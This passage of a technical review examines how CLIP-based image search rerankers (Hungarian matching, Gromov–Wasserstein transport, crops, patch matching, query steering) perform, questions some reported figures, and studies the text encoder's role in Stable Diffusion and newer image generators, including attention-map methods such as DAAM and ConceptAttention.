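In the example, let the distance between the two query objects be 0.7 and the distance between the two candidate objects be 0.4, and set $\beta$ to 0.5. Each object has a weight of 0.5. For the plan that pairs cube with cube and sphere with sphere:

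1. The transport cost is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.
2. The distances differ by 0.3, which gives 0.09 when squared. The sum counts this pair of objects in both orders, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, so the structural term is 2 × 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.045.
3. The total is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.045 = 0.0975.

The opposite pairing has a transport cost of 0.55 and the same structural term, for a total of 0.2975. With two objects on each side, each set has only one distance, so the structural term is the same for both complete pairings. With three or more objects, it can differ between pairings.

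The distances $D^Q$ and $D^C$ in the structural term are between phrase embeddings, so they contain no information about where anything is in the picture. A cube to the left of a sphere gives the same two phrases as a cube to the right of one, so both scenes get the same score. Prakash and colleagues nevertheless describe the term as a check that the objects are in the right arrangement.

The term also adds little when both sets are in the same space. If every query phrase has an identical partner in the candidate, the distances within the two sets are also identical. Gromov–Wasserstein is more useful when the items in one set can't be compared directly with those in the other. For example, *Multimodal Alignment Through Joint Kernel Entropic Gromov--Wasserstein Optimal Transport* (2026) uses it to align DINOv3 with a separately trained text encoder.

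### Results by method

The table gives Recall@1 for each way of ranking. Prakash and colleagues didn't report the linear map for the last two datasets.

| Dataset | CLIP | CLIP, Hungarian | CLIP, FGW | Linear map | Linear map, Hungarian | Linear map, FGW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 3.5% | 16.4% | 5.1% | 72.3% | 97.6% | 81.3% |
| Urban1K | 42.8% | 78.4% | 56.3% | 74.3% | 91.1% | 83.6% |
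| SugarCrepe | 8.7% | 43.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 52.5% | 11.5% |
| CLEVR-HOPE | 5.0% | 68.3% | 68.2% | — | — | — |
| Visual Genome | 9.1% | 72.5% | 24.9% | — | — | — |

Hungarian matching produced the largest gains, including the increases to 78.4% on Urban1K and 72.5% on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed object annotations. FGW performed as well only on CLEVR-HOPE, and on SugarCrepe it did not change plain CLIP's Recall@1.

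Prakash and colleagues argue that FGW's strength is ordering the rest of the list, because one-to-one matching gives many candidates the same score. Their figures don't support this. Recall@k can't fall as k grows, so Hungarian matching on Visual Genome must have a Recall@10 of at least 72.5%, while FGW's was 46.2%. On Urban1K, where they reported both, Hungarian matching reached 86.1% and FGW 79.3%. Exact ties should also be rare, since each cost is a sum of cosine distances, which differ whenever the phrases differ.

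One possible reason for FGW's poor result on Visual Genome is that it has to match every object in the candidate image. Suppose someone searches for a red car, and the right photograph shows a red car and a tree. Matching the query to the car costs 0, and matching it to the tree costs 0.8. Hungarian matching pairs the cars and ignores the tree, for a total cost of 0. Optimal transport sends half the query's weight to the tree, for a total cost of 0.4. A photograph of only an orange car, at a cost of 0.2, would then rank higher. Partial transport avoids this by leaving some items unmatched, and *Learning Image-Text Matching with Optimal Partial Transport* (2026) applies it to words and image regions.

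Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. With the linear map, FGW ranked the right shapes image first for 81.3% of queries. An exact match gets the highest grade, so NDCG@1 should be at least about 0.81, but the paper gives 0.4 for a sample of 200 queries.

The appendix repeats the experiments with SigLIP, but its SigLIP baselines without reranking are identical to CLIP's on all three datasets. On Urban1K, for example, both models are listed with a Recall@1 of 42.8%, a Recall@5 of 67.3% and a Recall@10 of 75.9%. Two different models are very unlikely to agree so exactly. *Vision-Free Retrieval* (Ntinou, Xenos and colleagues, 2025) reports a Recall@1 on Urban1K of 62.1% for a SigLIP model, and 46.5% and 51.4% for two CLIP models. The appendix is therefore not good evidence that the method works with SigLIP.

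The SugarCrepe scores also measure something different from usual. SugarCrepe normally gives a model one image and two captions, one of them slightly altered, so guessing would be right half the time. Prakash and colleagues turned it into a search through a collection, so a Recall@1 of 43.9% doesn't show how often the reranker would reject the altered caption.

### Knowing what the image contains

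The reranker compares text with text, so the image affects this second stage only through the shortlist. For each candidate, Prakash and colleagues took the objects and attributes from the dataset's annotations, wrote them as phrases and encoded them with CLIP's *text* encoder.

This makes the task far easier than ordinary image search. If the query lists the objects in the right image and the annotations use the same words, the two sets of vectors are identical and both methods give them a cost of zero, so reranking amounts to looking up the right entry. The CLEVR-HOPE results are consistent with this. FGW's Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10 were all 68.2%, which means it ranked the right image either first or outside the top ten. In a separate analysis with a shortlist of 50, the right image was on the list for 52.2% of queries and FGW's Recall@10 was 52.1%. Reaching 68.2% would need a shortlist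 of more than 100, because the right image was among CLIP's top 100 for only 66.9% of queries.

A search engine with such annotations wouldn't need CLIP to find a large red rubber sphere, because it could search the annotations directly. The experiment shows that sets of phrases preserve information that an average loses, but not that a search engine could get those sets from unlabelled photographs.

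For Urban1K, it is unclear how the researchers obtained the objects for each candidate image. The dataset pairs each photograph with a long caption, which is also the query. If the researchers took the candidate's objects from that caption, the reranker compared the query with itself. *AutoConcept* (2026), a reranker for searches that combine a photograph with a requested change, states in its full title that it needs metadata for the candidates.

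### Replacing annotations with generated descriptions

Ntinou and colleagues had a vision-language model write the missing descriptions, first in prose and then as a list of each image's objects and their attributes. A text encoder with 0.3 billion parameters compared the query with these descriptions, and the search itself used no image embeddings.

On Urban1K, this system reached a Recall@1 of 86.9% before extra training and 97.1% after training on descriptions of 1.5 million other images. Both are higher than the 78.4% from CLIP with Hungarian matching, although the system had no human annotations. It also used one vector for each description, so good results on Urban1K don't require matching sets of objects.

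Binding each word to the right object is harder. When two SugarCrepe captions differed only by a swap of objects or attributes, the system without extra training chose the right one 61.6% of the time, about the same as CLIP. Training raised this to 75.6%. Converting an image to text doesn't by itself ensure that a text encoder preserves which word belongs to which object.

Descriptions also leave things out. Ntinou and colleagues' descriptions contained the names of 69% of the object categories that COCO's annotators had marked, counting only exact matches. *Beyond Appearance* (2026) reports an extreme case, recognising places in a forest. Recall@1 was 87.5% with image embeddings but 22.1% with the best captions, because captions of the same place were hardly more alike than captions of different places.

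Other rerankers give each candidate to a large model separately. In *Towards Vision-Free CIR* (2026), a language model reads the candidate's caption and gives it a score from 0 to 10. *PinPoint* (2026) instead shows the candidate image to a vision-language model and asks whether it is relevant. If the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" are $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$, the ranking uses

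$$P(\text{relevant})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}})}}.$$

Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88. This method needs no annotations or list of objects, but the large model has to run once for every image on the shortlist.

### Finding the objects in the picture

Rerankers can also take image regions directly from the pixels. The closest comparison with the CLEVR-HOPE experiment is *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026). Its method cuts each image into many overlapping crops of fixed sizes and shapes, and splits the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog". CLIP's frozen encoders compute a vector for every crop, every phrase and the full caption. The method then matches each phrase, and the full caption, to its most similar crop, and averages these similarities to get the score.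 It needs a program to parse the caption, but no information about the image beyond its pixels.

They tested this on scenes like those in CLEVR-HOPE. Each test has two images and two captions with the same words, but with a property such as colour swapped between objects. A model passes only if it scores each image highest with its own caption and each caption highest with its own image. A model that scored at random would pass 16.7% of the time.

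| Model | One vector, average | Crops, average | Crops, colour | Crops, size | Crops, material | Crops, quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.4% | 24.9% | 76.5% | 4.7% | 15.7% | 2.5% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 4.5% | 47.6% | 94.9% | 7.1% | 68.3% | 20.2% |
| SigLIP 2 giant | 4.8% | 56.4% | 96.2% | 18.1% | 91.7% | 19.7% |

The large gain for colour is real, since the encoders had only pixels and captions. Size hardly benefits, probably because the encoder enlarges every crop to the same dimensions, so a small cube can fill as much of the input as a large one. Crops of single objects also help little with counting.

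Miranda and colleagues then trained a small transformer to compare image patches with caption tokens, again without changing CLIP. On SugarCrepe's usual test, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 86.3%, slightly above the 85.5% they got by retraining all of CLIP. On the swapped scenes, the best version with CLIP passed 15.1% of the tests, which is ten times the original score but no better than random scoring.

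Comparing the phrases with crops matters because splitting the caption doesn't help if the image is still one vector. *ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph with a blue scooter and a green vintage car. CLIP's vector for the whole image was more similar to "blue vintage car" than to "green vintage car".

An object detector can replace the fixed crops. Vongala, Srivastava and Košecká (2025), in *Compositional Image-Text Matching and Retrieval by Grounding Entities*, reranked CLIP's top ten images in this way. A language model extracts phrases from the query, and the detector finds the region for each phrase. CLIP then encodes each region with the rest of the image blacked out. The new image vector is

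$$I=e_I+\sum_k s_k e_k,$$

where $e_I$ is the vector for the whole image, $e_k$ is the vector for region $k$, and $s_k$ is the similarity between that region and its phrase. Recall@1 improved on the previous best method by 12% on Flickr30k but only 0.4% on COCO. The method still adds all the objects into one vector. On a test where two images differed in a single element, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 92.4% when the subject differed, but only from 68.5% to 69.5% when the relation did.

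Detectors of this kind are slow for search because they combine the image with the text before they draw any boxes. *SearchAD* (2026) explains that an engine can store only their intermediate image features in advance. Fixed crops don't depend on the query, so an engine could embed them all beforehand, but it would have to store many vectors per image.

### Matching words with image patches

A reranker can also use a vision transformer's patch vectors instead of crops. *Do All Visual Tokens Matter Equally?* (2026) gives the common "late interaction" score, in which each of the $M$ query tokens $q_j$ picks its most similar image token $v_i$:

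$$S=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_i\;q_j\cdot v_i.$$

A 24 by 24 grid of patches requires storing 576 vectors per image instead of one. The formula also allows several words to match the same patch. In an image with a red cube and a blue sphere, "red" can match the cube's patches whether the query contains "red cube" or "red sphere".

Optimal transport limits how much weight each patch can accept, so the words cannot all be matched to the same patch. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this to compare two candidate captions for one image, with frozen CLIP encoders and about half a million trained parameters. Words with no counterpart in the image can be matched to an empty "null" patch. Unlike the FGW reranker's score, the *BindCLIP* score includes the position of each patch, so it can represent the image's actual layout.

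On a strict test of spatial relations, the number of image pairs with both arrangements right rose from 4 to 17 out of 410. Accuracy on SugarCrepe rose only from 78.4% to 79.2%, and the uncertainty interval for that gain includes zero. On captions with a changed relation, accuracy rose by 4.6 points.

Song and colleagues also tested what the transport plan contributes by replacing it with one that gave every word and patch the same total weight but removed the information about which word went with which patch. Accuracy fell by between 4.7 and 14.3 points on four kinds of spatial test, and by at most 2.6 points on the other four. This test is much better evidence for structured matching than a comparison with plain CLIP, because only the pairing changed. But the method scores two captions against each other, so it would need changes before it could rank a shortlist of images.

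A simpler score can appear to do better because of a flaw in the test. When Song and colleagues added ordinary word-to-patch similarities to CLIP's score, SugarCrepe accuracy rose by up to 1.8 points, more than with their own method. But many of SugarCrepe's wrong captions are longer than the right ones, and the simple score tended to be higher for short captions. The advantage disappeared when both captions had the same length. *Flow-CLIP* (2026) reports a related problem in trained scorers. Much of their improvement on word order also occurs without matching words to patches, although matching further improved attribute binding.

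### Steering a query locally

Prakash and colleagues also changed the query. To strengthen one attribute of an object, they took the text embedding of the wanted phrase, such as "toppled bottle", and subtracted the embedding of a contrasting phrase, such as "upright bottle". They scaled the difference to a unit vector $v$ and added it to the query with strength $\alpha$.

They call this *local* steering because the direction comes from the particular noun, instead of one direction for "toppled" applying to everything. This makes sense if a concept's direction varies between objects. But apart from a rescaling that affects all images equally, steering changes an image's score by $\alpha\,x\cdot v$, which depends on how well the image embedding $x$ fits the direction. A distant image can therefore gain as much as a near one, which conflicts with the paper's conclusion that steering leaves distant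 items unchanged.

For the main test, an image generator made pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, such as an open and a closed door, and a vision-language model checked that the attributes were visible. With moderate values of $\alpha$, steering improved both Recall@k and the share of results with the desired attribute. Steering also helped with the coloured shapes, but on Visual Genome's photographs, results got worse as $\alpha$ increased. In the published examples, the query already contained the attribute word, as in "clear lake in an open landscape", and steering gave that word more influence.

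On CLEVR-HOPE, the researchers examined 408 cases where CLIP had returned a scene with an attribute on the wrong object. In 314 cases the attribute was colour, material or size, and steering the affected object's vector corrected every one. The other 94 involved shape, which the researchers couldn't steer separately because shape words such as "cube" are themselves the nouns that name the objects. Yet with steering, Recall@10 for the full queries, which describe whole scenes, fell from 23.0% to 14.4%.

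Zhang and colleagues steer individual words and then keep them separate. For "a yellow cylinder and a red cube", their method moves the vector for "cube" towards "red" and away from "yellow":

$$t'_{\text{cube}}=t_{\text{cube}}+b_{\text{red}}-b_{\text{yellow}}.$$

To calculate $b_{\text{red}}$, they take objects similar to a cube, encode each with and without the word "red", and average the differences. They also add the original vector for "cube" to the vector for "red", so that "red" is less likely to match patches of the cylinder. They then use each word's vector to find its patches in the image. They adapt the idea from Magnet, a method that corrects mixed-up attributes in text-to-image generators by changing the prompt's vectors.

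## What the text encoder contributes in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder turns the prompt into vectors before denoising starts, and those vectors then stay the same. If the prompt "a brown boat and a blue cat" produces a blue boat and a brown cat, the error could come from the encoder or the denoiser. The prompt vectors may fail to link each colour to its object, or the denoiser may fail to use links that are there, much as cosine similarity fails to use such links in image search.

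### Predicting human ratings at each stage

Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) concluded in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* that CLIP determines the meaning and the denoiser only turns it into a picture. They used 1,000 nouns for common objects, with human ratings from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes such as "is it dangerous?" and "is it lightweight?". Each rating was the median of at least three people's answers.

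They used each noun alone as a prompt and generated 50 pictures of it from different random noise. During generation, they recorded vectors at three places: the layers of the text encoder, the U-Net's bottleneck (its middle, where the grid is smallest), and the U-Net's output after each of the 50 denoising steps. For every place and attribute, they trained a ridge regression on 800 nouns to predict the ratings of the other 200, and repeated this until every noun had been in the test set.

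On the finished latents, 99.74% of these probes did significantly better than chance. The latents therefore contain some linear information about nearly every attribute, though a probe can beat chance and still predict badly.

The evidence for CLIP's contribution comes from the average error, which was smallest after the text encoder's last layer. At the U-Net's output, the average error grew during the early steps and then levelled off. At the U-Net's bottleneck, it was lower than at the output and hardly changed between steps, probably because cross-attention adds CLIP's vectors to the U-Net just before that point.

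### What a comparison of errors can show

This ordering is weaker evidence than it looks, because an ideal probe could never do better on the latent than on CLIP's output. Let $W$ be the noun, $C$ the text encoder's output and $X$ the finished latent. The denoiser computes $X$ from $C$ and random noise that has nothing to do with the noun, so

$$I(W;X)\le I(W;C),$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one contains about the other. The ratings belong to the noun and not to the picture, so denoising can lose information about them but can't add any. Whatever else the denoiser contributes to a picture of a bear, such as its pose or the forest behind it, has no effect on the score, because all 50 bear pictures have the same ratings.

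A linear probe also suits CLIP's vectors better than the latents. Each entry of a latent belongs to a position in the picture, so moving the bear from left to right changes the probe's input completely. The results for size attributes, such as "is it bigger than a car?", fit this explanation. Errors on these attributes were below average at the U-Net's bottleneck but above average at its output. Braunstein and colleagues suggest that no single position in the output contains the object's size.

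However, the U-Net's output was more human-like than CLIP if "human-like" means relating attributes to each other as people do. For each pair of attributes, Braunstein and colleagues checked whether the probes' weights were related in the same way as the human ratings. The two agreed for 64.8% of pairs in CLIP, 70.9% at the bottleneck and 75.8% at the U-Net's output. They nevertheless count it in CLIP's favour that it separates many attributes that people's ratings link.

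The probes show that CLIP arranges nouns in a useful way, because a probe trained on 800 nouns can rate the other 200. It couldn't do this if every noun had a random vector, even though the vector would still identify the noun. Testing whether the denoiser uses this arrangement requires changing the vectors.

### Removing some of the prompt's vectors

*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) studies Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model's text encoder always produces 77 vectors: one for a start marker, one for each token of the prompt, one for an end marker, and padding vectors for the remaining positions. This version pads by repeating the end marker. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the end and padding vectors can contain information from the whole prompt, while the vector for the first word contains nothing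 about later words. CLIP's training compares only the end vector with images.

The researchers used 458 prompts that each make the model reproduce a particular training image. They changed some of the vectors and compared the new picture with the original using a copy-detection score, where anything above 0.5 counts as a copy.

| Change to the vectors | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|
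| End vector set to zero | 0.95 |
| Padding replaced with copies of the end vector | 0.85 |
| Prompt and padding replaced with copies of the end vector | 0.49 |
| Prompt vectors set to zero | 0.42 |
| Padding set to zero | 0.07 |
| End vector and padding set to zero | 0.04 |

The vectors at the words' own positions weren't enough to reproduce the picture, and removing them did less damage than removing the padding vectors. Yet a probe could easily identify the word "bear" from the vector at its position, so a probe can find information in a vector that the denoiser hardly uses.

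These results may not hold for ordinary prompts. On 1,500 prompts that don't reproduce a training image, setting 70% of the padding to zero lowered the average match between picture and prompt only from 0.35 to 0.34. Zeros are also unlike the encoder's normal output, so a bad picture doesn't prove that the zeroed vectors contained the missing content.

### Diffusion Lens and Conceptor

Two earlier methods used the image generator itself to interpret text representations. Diffusion Lens, which Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, introduced, draws pictures from the text encoder's intermediate layers. It takes the vectors $h^{l}$ after layer $l$, applies the encoder's final normalisation, and passes the result to the denoiser in place of the usual output:

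$$\text{image}_l=\text{Diff}\big(\text{LN}(h^{l})\big).$$

One study compared images generated from different layers of the text encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a CLIP-style encoder, and DeepFloyd, which uses T5. Single objects appeared at earlier layers than objects with a colour, and pairs of coloured objects appeared last. For the prompt "a green cat and a blue rocket", intermediate layers produced a green cat and a blue rocket in separate images, but the image from the last layer failed to combine them.

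Toker and colleagues then examined prompts with two coloured objects that usually failed, and found that each object had appeared in its correct colour at some earlier layer in 30% of Stable Diffusion's failures and 60% of DeepFloyd's. In most of its failures, therefore, Stable Diffusion seemed unable to give an object its colour at all, rather than unable to combine two correct objects. The percentages are rough, because checking several layers gives several chances of getting a correct picture by luck. The denoiser was also trained only on the last layer's output, so an earlier layer may produce a bad picture because of its unfamiliar format, even if it contains the right content.

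Conceptor, from Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, works on the word vectors that enter the text encoder. It describes a concept as a weighted mix of other words in CLIP's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens:

$$w^{*}=\sum_{i=1}^{50}\alpha_i w_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0.$$

To find the weights for "crane", the researchers generated 100 pictures from a prompt containing that word. They then trained a small network to weight every word in the vocabulary so that the weighted mix of words helped the denoiser remove noise from those pictures as well as possible. The 50 words with the largest weights form the description.

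The weighted mix of words for "crane" included "stork". The generated pictures showed a machine, but reducing the weight of "stork" changed the machine's shape, which suggests that the model had combined the two meanings of "crane" in one object. Across 188 concepts, pictures made from such mixes had an average CLIP similarity of 86.2 to the originals, compared with 83.0 for the best alternative.

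However, what a word's weight means depends on the rest of the mix. On its own, the word "link" produced a video game character, but in the mix for "bridge" it added a solid span between the two sides. Conceptor also fits its weights through the text encoder and the denoiser together, so the weights don't show which of the two connects cranes with storks.

### Repairing pictures by editing the embeddings

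If the text encoder causes some of the errors in a picture, editing its output should correct them without any change to the denoiser. *TIE* tests this by editing the output once, before denoising. The paper first examines why objects or attributes go missing, which happens more often to those mentioned later in the prompt. It finds that the vectors of missing concepts tended to lie closer to the average direction of CLIP's token vectors.

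To test whether this closeness causes the omissions, the researchers rotated concept vectors by a fixed distance without changing their length. Rotating them towards the average direction raised the share of missing concepts from 27.3% to 35.7%, and rotating them away lowered it to 22.3%. Rotations of the same size in random directions made almost no difference. This is good causal evidence that the position of the text vectors affects what appears in the picture, although most of the omissions remained even after the vectors were rotated away from the average.

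They also blocked attention to the attribute word inside the text encoder. This raised the rate of missing concepts by 58.5 percentage points in the first layer, but by only 1.0 in a middle layer. Blocking function words in the first layer moved the final vectors 8.4 times as far but raised the rate by only 1.5 points. The other tokens probably collect the information about an attribute in the early layers, so blocking its position later removes little. This would also help explain why Kim and No did less damage by deleting the word vectors than by deleting the padding.

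The edit itself has two parts. One strengthens the vectors of concepts that are likely to go missing, together with the end vectors. It arranges these vectors in a matrix, splits the matrix into separate directions, and enlarges the strongest directions most. The other part adjusts how words relate to each other. It moves a colour and its object closer together, and pushes unrelated pairs apart:

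$$\tilde c_{\text{blue}}=(1-\alpha)\,c_{\text{blue}}+\alpha\,c_{\text{cat}},\qquad \tilde c_{\text{blue}}=(1+\beta)\,c_{\text{blue}}-\beta\,c_{\text{boat}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the new vector for "blue" is 90% "blue" and 10% "cat". A language parser determines which words belong together, and attention in the encoder's first layer sets the size of each change. This attention alone is a weak guide to binding. A correct pair scored higher than an incorrect one at least 96% of the time, but this fell to 62–66% after controlling for the distance between the words. The parser therefore provides much of the information about which colour goes with which object.

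The test used T2I-CompBench, a set of prompts with several objects and attributes. A vision-language model scores each picture from 0 to 1 by answering questions about it.

| Generator | Edit | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | None | 0.594 | 0.507 | 0.596 | 0.625 | 9.8 |
| SDXL | Magnet | 0.683 | 0.508 | 0.596 | 0.624 | 10.7 |
| SDXL | TIE | 0.700 | 0.563 | 0.670 | 0.632 | 11.9 |
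| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.746 | 0.661 | 10.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | TIE | 0.794 | 0.612 | 0.760 | 0.659 | 10.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | None | 0.777 | 0.612 | 0.752 | 0.684 | 15.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | TIE | 0.783 | 0.619 | 0.755 | 0.693 | 17.1 |

In SDXL, which relies entirely on CLIP for text, the edit clearly improved colour, shape and texture but barely changed spatial relations. The gains were much smaller in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which also uses T5 and already did better without the edit.

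*STEDiff* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains with SDXL. The method splits "a man riding a bicycle and a woman walking a dog" into two clauses, strengthens each clause's vectors, and puts them back into the prompt. The results give less information about the text encoder because the method also adjusts the latent picture during the early denoising steps. This adjustment reduces two extra losses, one of which concentrates each word's attention.

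The full method raised SDXL's colour score from 0.637 to 0.701 and its texture score from 0.564 to 0.697. Without the two losses, the colour score was only 0.565, lower than that of unmodified SDXL, and the texture score was 0.582. The improvement in colour therefore depended on changes made during denoising. Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. ToMe, an earlier method that merges the vectors of related words, has a colour score of 0.658 in *STEDiff* and 0.516 in *TIE*.

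*TIE* shows that better prompt vectors can correct some pictures without any change to the denoiser. This doesn't prove that the text encoder caused all those errors. The original vector for "cat" could have been good but given too little weight by the denoiser, and a stronger vector could compensate for that.

### Text encoders in newer generators

CLIP's role has shrunk in newer open-weight generators. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 both combine CLIP with T5, but in FLUX.1 CLIP provides only the pooled vector, as *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) describes.

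| Generator | Source of the token vectors | Role of CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | Only text encoder |
| SDXL | Two CLIP encoders | Only kind of text encoder |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | Two CLIP encoders and T5 | Token vectors and pooled vector |
| FLUX.1 | T5 | Pooled vector only |
| Qwen-Image | A vision-language model | None |
| i1 | T5Gemma, a newer model of the T5 type | None |

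According to *GRAN-TED* (2025), Seedream combines a large language model with a model that represents the shapes of written characters, which helps it generate pictures with text in two languages.

Developers have good reason to replace CLIP. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found an average score of 0.622 with CLIP and 0.741 with T5, although that T5 encoder is 13 times larger. Large language models did worse than T5 when the generator used only their last layer. *GRAN-TED* cites later work in which averaging the normalised vectors from all layers worked better than using any single layer. This fits with Diffusion Lens, which found that an earlier layer of T5 or CLIP sometimes gave a correct picture when the last one didn't.

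Adding CLIP to a stronger encoder may still help, but another encoder can help about as much. When Zeng and colleagues added a modern CLIP-style encoder to T5Gemma, a prompt-following score rose from 84.7 to 85.7. Adding a second T5-type encoder instead raised it to 85.6. They concluded that it can be more effective to keep one strong encoder and enlarge the adapter, the small network that converts the encoder's vectors for the denoiser.

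Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, tested directly how much two newer generators depend on CLIP's pooled vector. They set the vector to zero and, in a separate run, removed the main text encoder, which is T5 in FLUX schnell and the language model Llama in HiDream-Fast. The short prompts had 10 tokens and the long ones 77. The table shows how well the pictures matched the prompts, measured by CLIP similarity:

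| Generator | Prompts | Unchanged | Without pooled CLIP vector | Without main text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX schnell | Short | 30.1 | 29.0 | 28.9 |
| FLUX schnell | Long | 33.1 | 32.8 | 30.7 |
| HiDream-Fast | Short | 30.3 | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| HiDream-Fast | Long | 32.9 | 32.9 | 16.8 |

CLIP still mattered for short prompts in FLUX schnell, but its pooled vector made no difference in HiDream-Fast. The conclusion that CLIP supplies the meaning of the prompt therefore holds for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, applies only in part to Stable Diffusion 3, and doesn't apply to models that have replaced CLIP. In all of these models, the denoiser can't recover information about the prompt that all its text encoders have lost.

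A vector with little effect in normal use can still steer a picture. If $y(p)$ is the signal that the generator computes from the pooled vector of prompt $p$ and the denoising step, Starodubcev and colleagues replace it with

$$y(p)+w\,\big(y(p_+)-y(p_-)\big).$$

When $p_+$ is "long hair" and $p_-$ is "short hair", the person in the picture gets longer hair. Being able to steer the image with a vector is not evidence that the generator relies on that vector for ordinary prompts.

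In generators that process text and image tokens together, the text vectors keep changing after the text encoder has finished. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) used probes on the denoisers of Stable Diffusion 3, 3.5 and FLUX.1 to predict from a token's vector whether the word was a noun, an adjective, a number, a spatial term or something else. The probes' accuracy fell from layer to layer, most steeply for spatial terms. The training loss depends only on the predicted image, so it doesn't directly reward preserving the text.

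Falling accuracy alone wouldn't show that useful information was lost, because the image tokens may already contain what was needed from the text. The researchers therefore added text vectors from early layers back into later ones, after rotating and rescaling them to fit. On GenEval, which tests objects, counts, colours and positions, this raised the overall score by 6.48% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 5.64% for FLUX.1. In these models, some errors that look like text encoder failures may therefore arise in the denoiser.

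## Locating a word's concept in the generated image

Researchers find the part of a generated image that corresponds to a word by mapping how strongly each image position attends to that word. If the map for "cat" outlines the cat accurately, that doesn't prove that attention to the word caused the cat to appear, because the attention may only follow a shape that other parts of the network have already formed.

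### Heat maps from cross-attention

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, turned cross-attention weights into a heat map for each word of a prompt. Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), collects the weights from every denoising step, every cross-attention layer and every attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer). The U-Net's layers have grids of different sizes, so DAAM first enlarges each grid to the size of the picture and then adds them up:

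$$D_k[x,y]=\sum_{t,\ell,h}\tilde A_{t,\ell,h,k}[x,y].$$

Here $\tilde A_{t,\ell,h,k}$ is the enlarged grid of weights for word $k$ at step $t$, layer $\ell$ and head $h$. Averaging the grids instead of adding them changes the map only by a constant factor.

Take a two-by-two grid with one layer, one head and two steps. The weights for "cat" might be:

| Position | Step 1 | Step 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
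| Top left | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Top right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom left | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bottom right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In a 512 by 512 pixel image, each value covers roughly a quarter of the picture, with smooth transitions. To get a sharp outline, DAAM keeps the positions whose value is at least a chosen share of the maximum. With a share of 0.4, the cut-off is 0.28, so DAAM marks the left half of the picture.

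The usual score for an outline is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the outline and the object itself divided by the total area they cover together. If the outline covers the top half of the image and the cat fills only the top left quarter, the IoU is 0.5.

Tang and colleagues outlined the objects in 200 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 by hand. For prompts taken from COCO captions, DAAM's average IoU with these outlines was 60.7%. Marking the whole picture scored 21.1%, and CLIPSeg, a model trained to outline objects, scored 71.6%. Swapping nouns between captions, which made the prompts improbable, lowered DAAM's score only to 58.3%.

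Overlap between two words' maps was also associated with missing objects. For prompts with two objects, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", both appeared in at least 72% of pictures when the maps overlapped little, but in at most 36% when they overlapped heavily. This doesn't prove that the overlap causes the failures. If the generator draws only one animal for some other reason, both words' maps may cover it because the picture contains no other animal.

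Attention maps for adjectives often spread well beyond the object the noun names. Tang and colleagues tested whether the adjective affects the rest of the picture by changing it while keeping the attention weights fixed. When they replaced "rusty" with "wooden" in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the shed turned wooden too. The adjective affected the background, but not necessarily through its own attention map. "Shed" comes after the adjective in the prompt, so the text encoder can mix "wooden" into the vector for "shed". The U-Net's other layers also pass information between neighbouring positions.

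Papers such as *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) still use DAAM as a baseline. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) refines DAAM by choosing the attention heads that respond most to a concept instead of averaging all of them.

### Concept tokens for diffusion transformers

In diffusion transformers with joint attention, the prompt vectors change from layer to layer, and adding a word to the prompt to locate its concept would change the image. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this change by using extra tokens that attend to the image but can't affect it.

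The user lists some concepts, such as "cat", "grass" and "sky", which don't have to be in the prompt. The T5 text encoder turns each into a vector, which then passes through the denoiser's layers using the weights meant for prompt tokens. In each layer, the concept tokens collect information from the image tokens and from each other:

$$o_c=\text{softmax}\big(q_c\,[k_x;k_c]^{\top}\big)\,[v_x;v_c],$$

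where $x$ marks image tokens, $c$ marks concept tokens, and $q$, $k$ and $v$ are queries, keys and values. The image and prompt tokens attend only to each other, as they would without the concepts, so the picture stays exactly the same.

ConceptAttention compares the attention *outputs* of the image and concept tokens instead of using the attention weights between them. For each image patch, it takes the dot product of the patch's output $o_x$ with every concept's output $o_c$ and applies a softmax over the concepts. If the only concepts are "cat" and "grass", with dot products of 2 and 1, the patch scores 0.73 for "cat" and 0.27 for "grass". The final map averages these scores over several layers.

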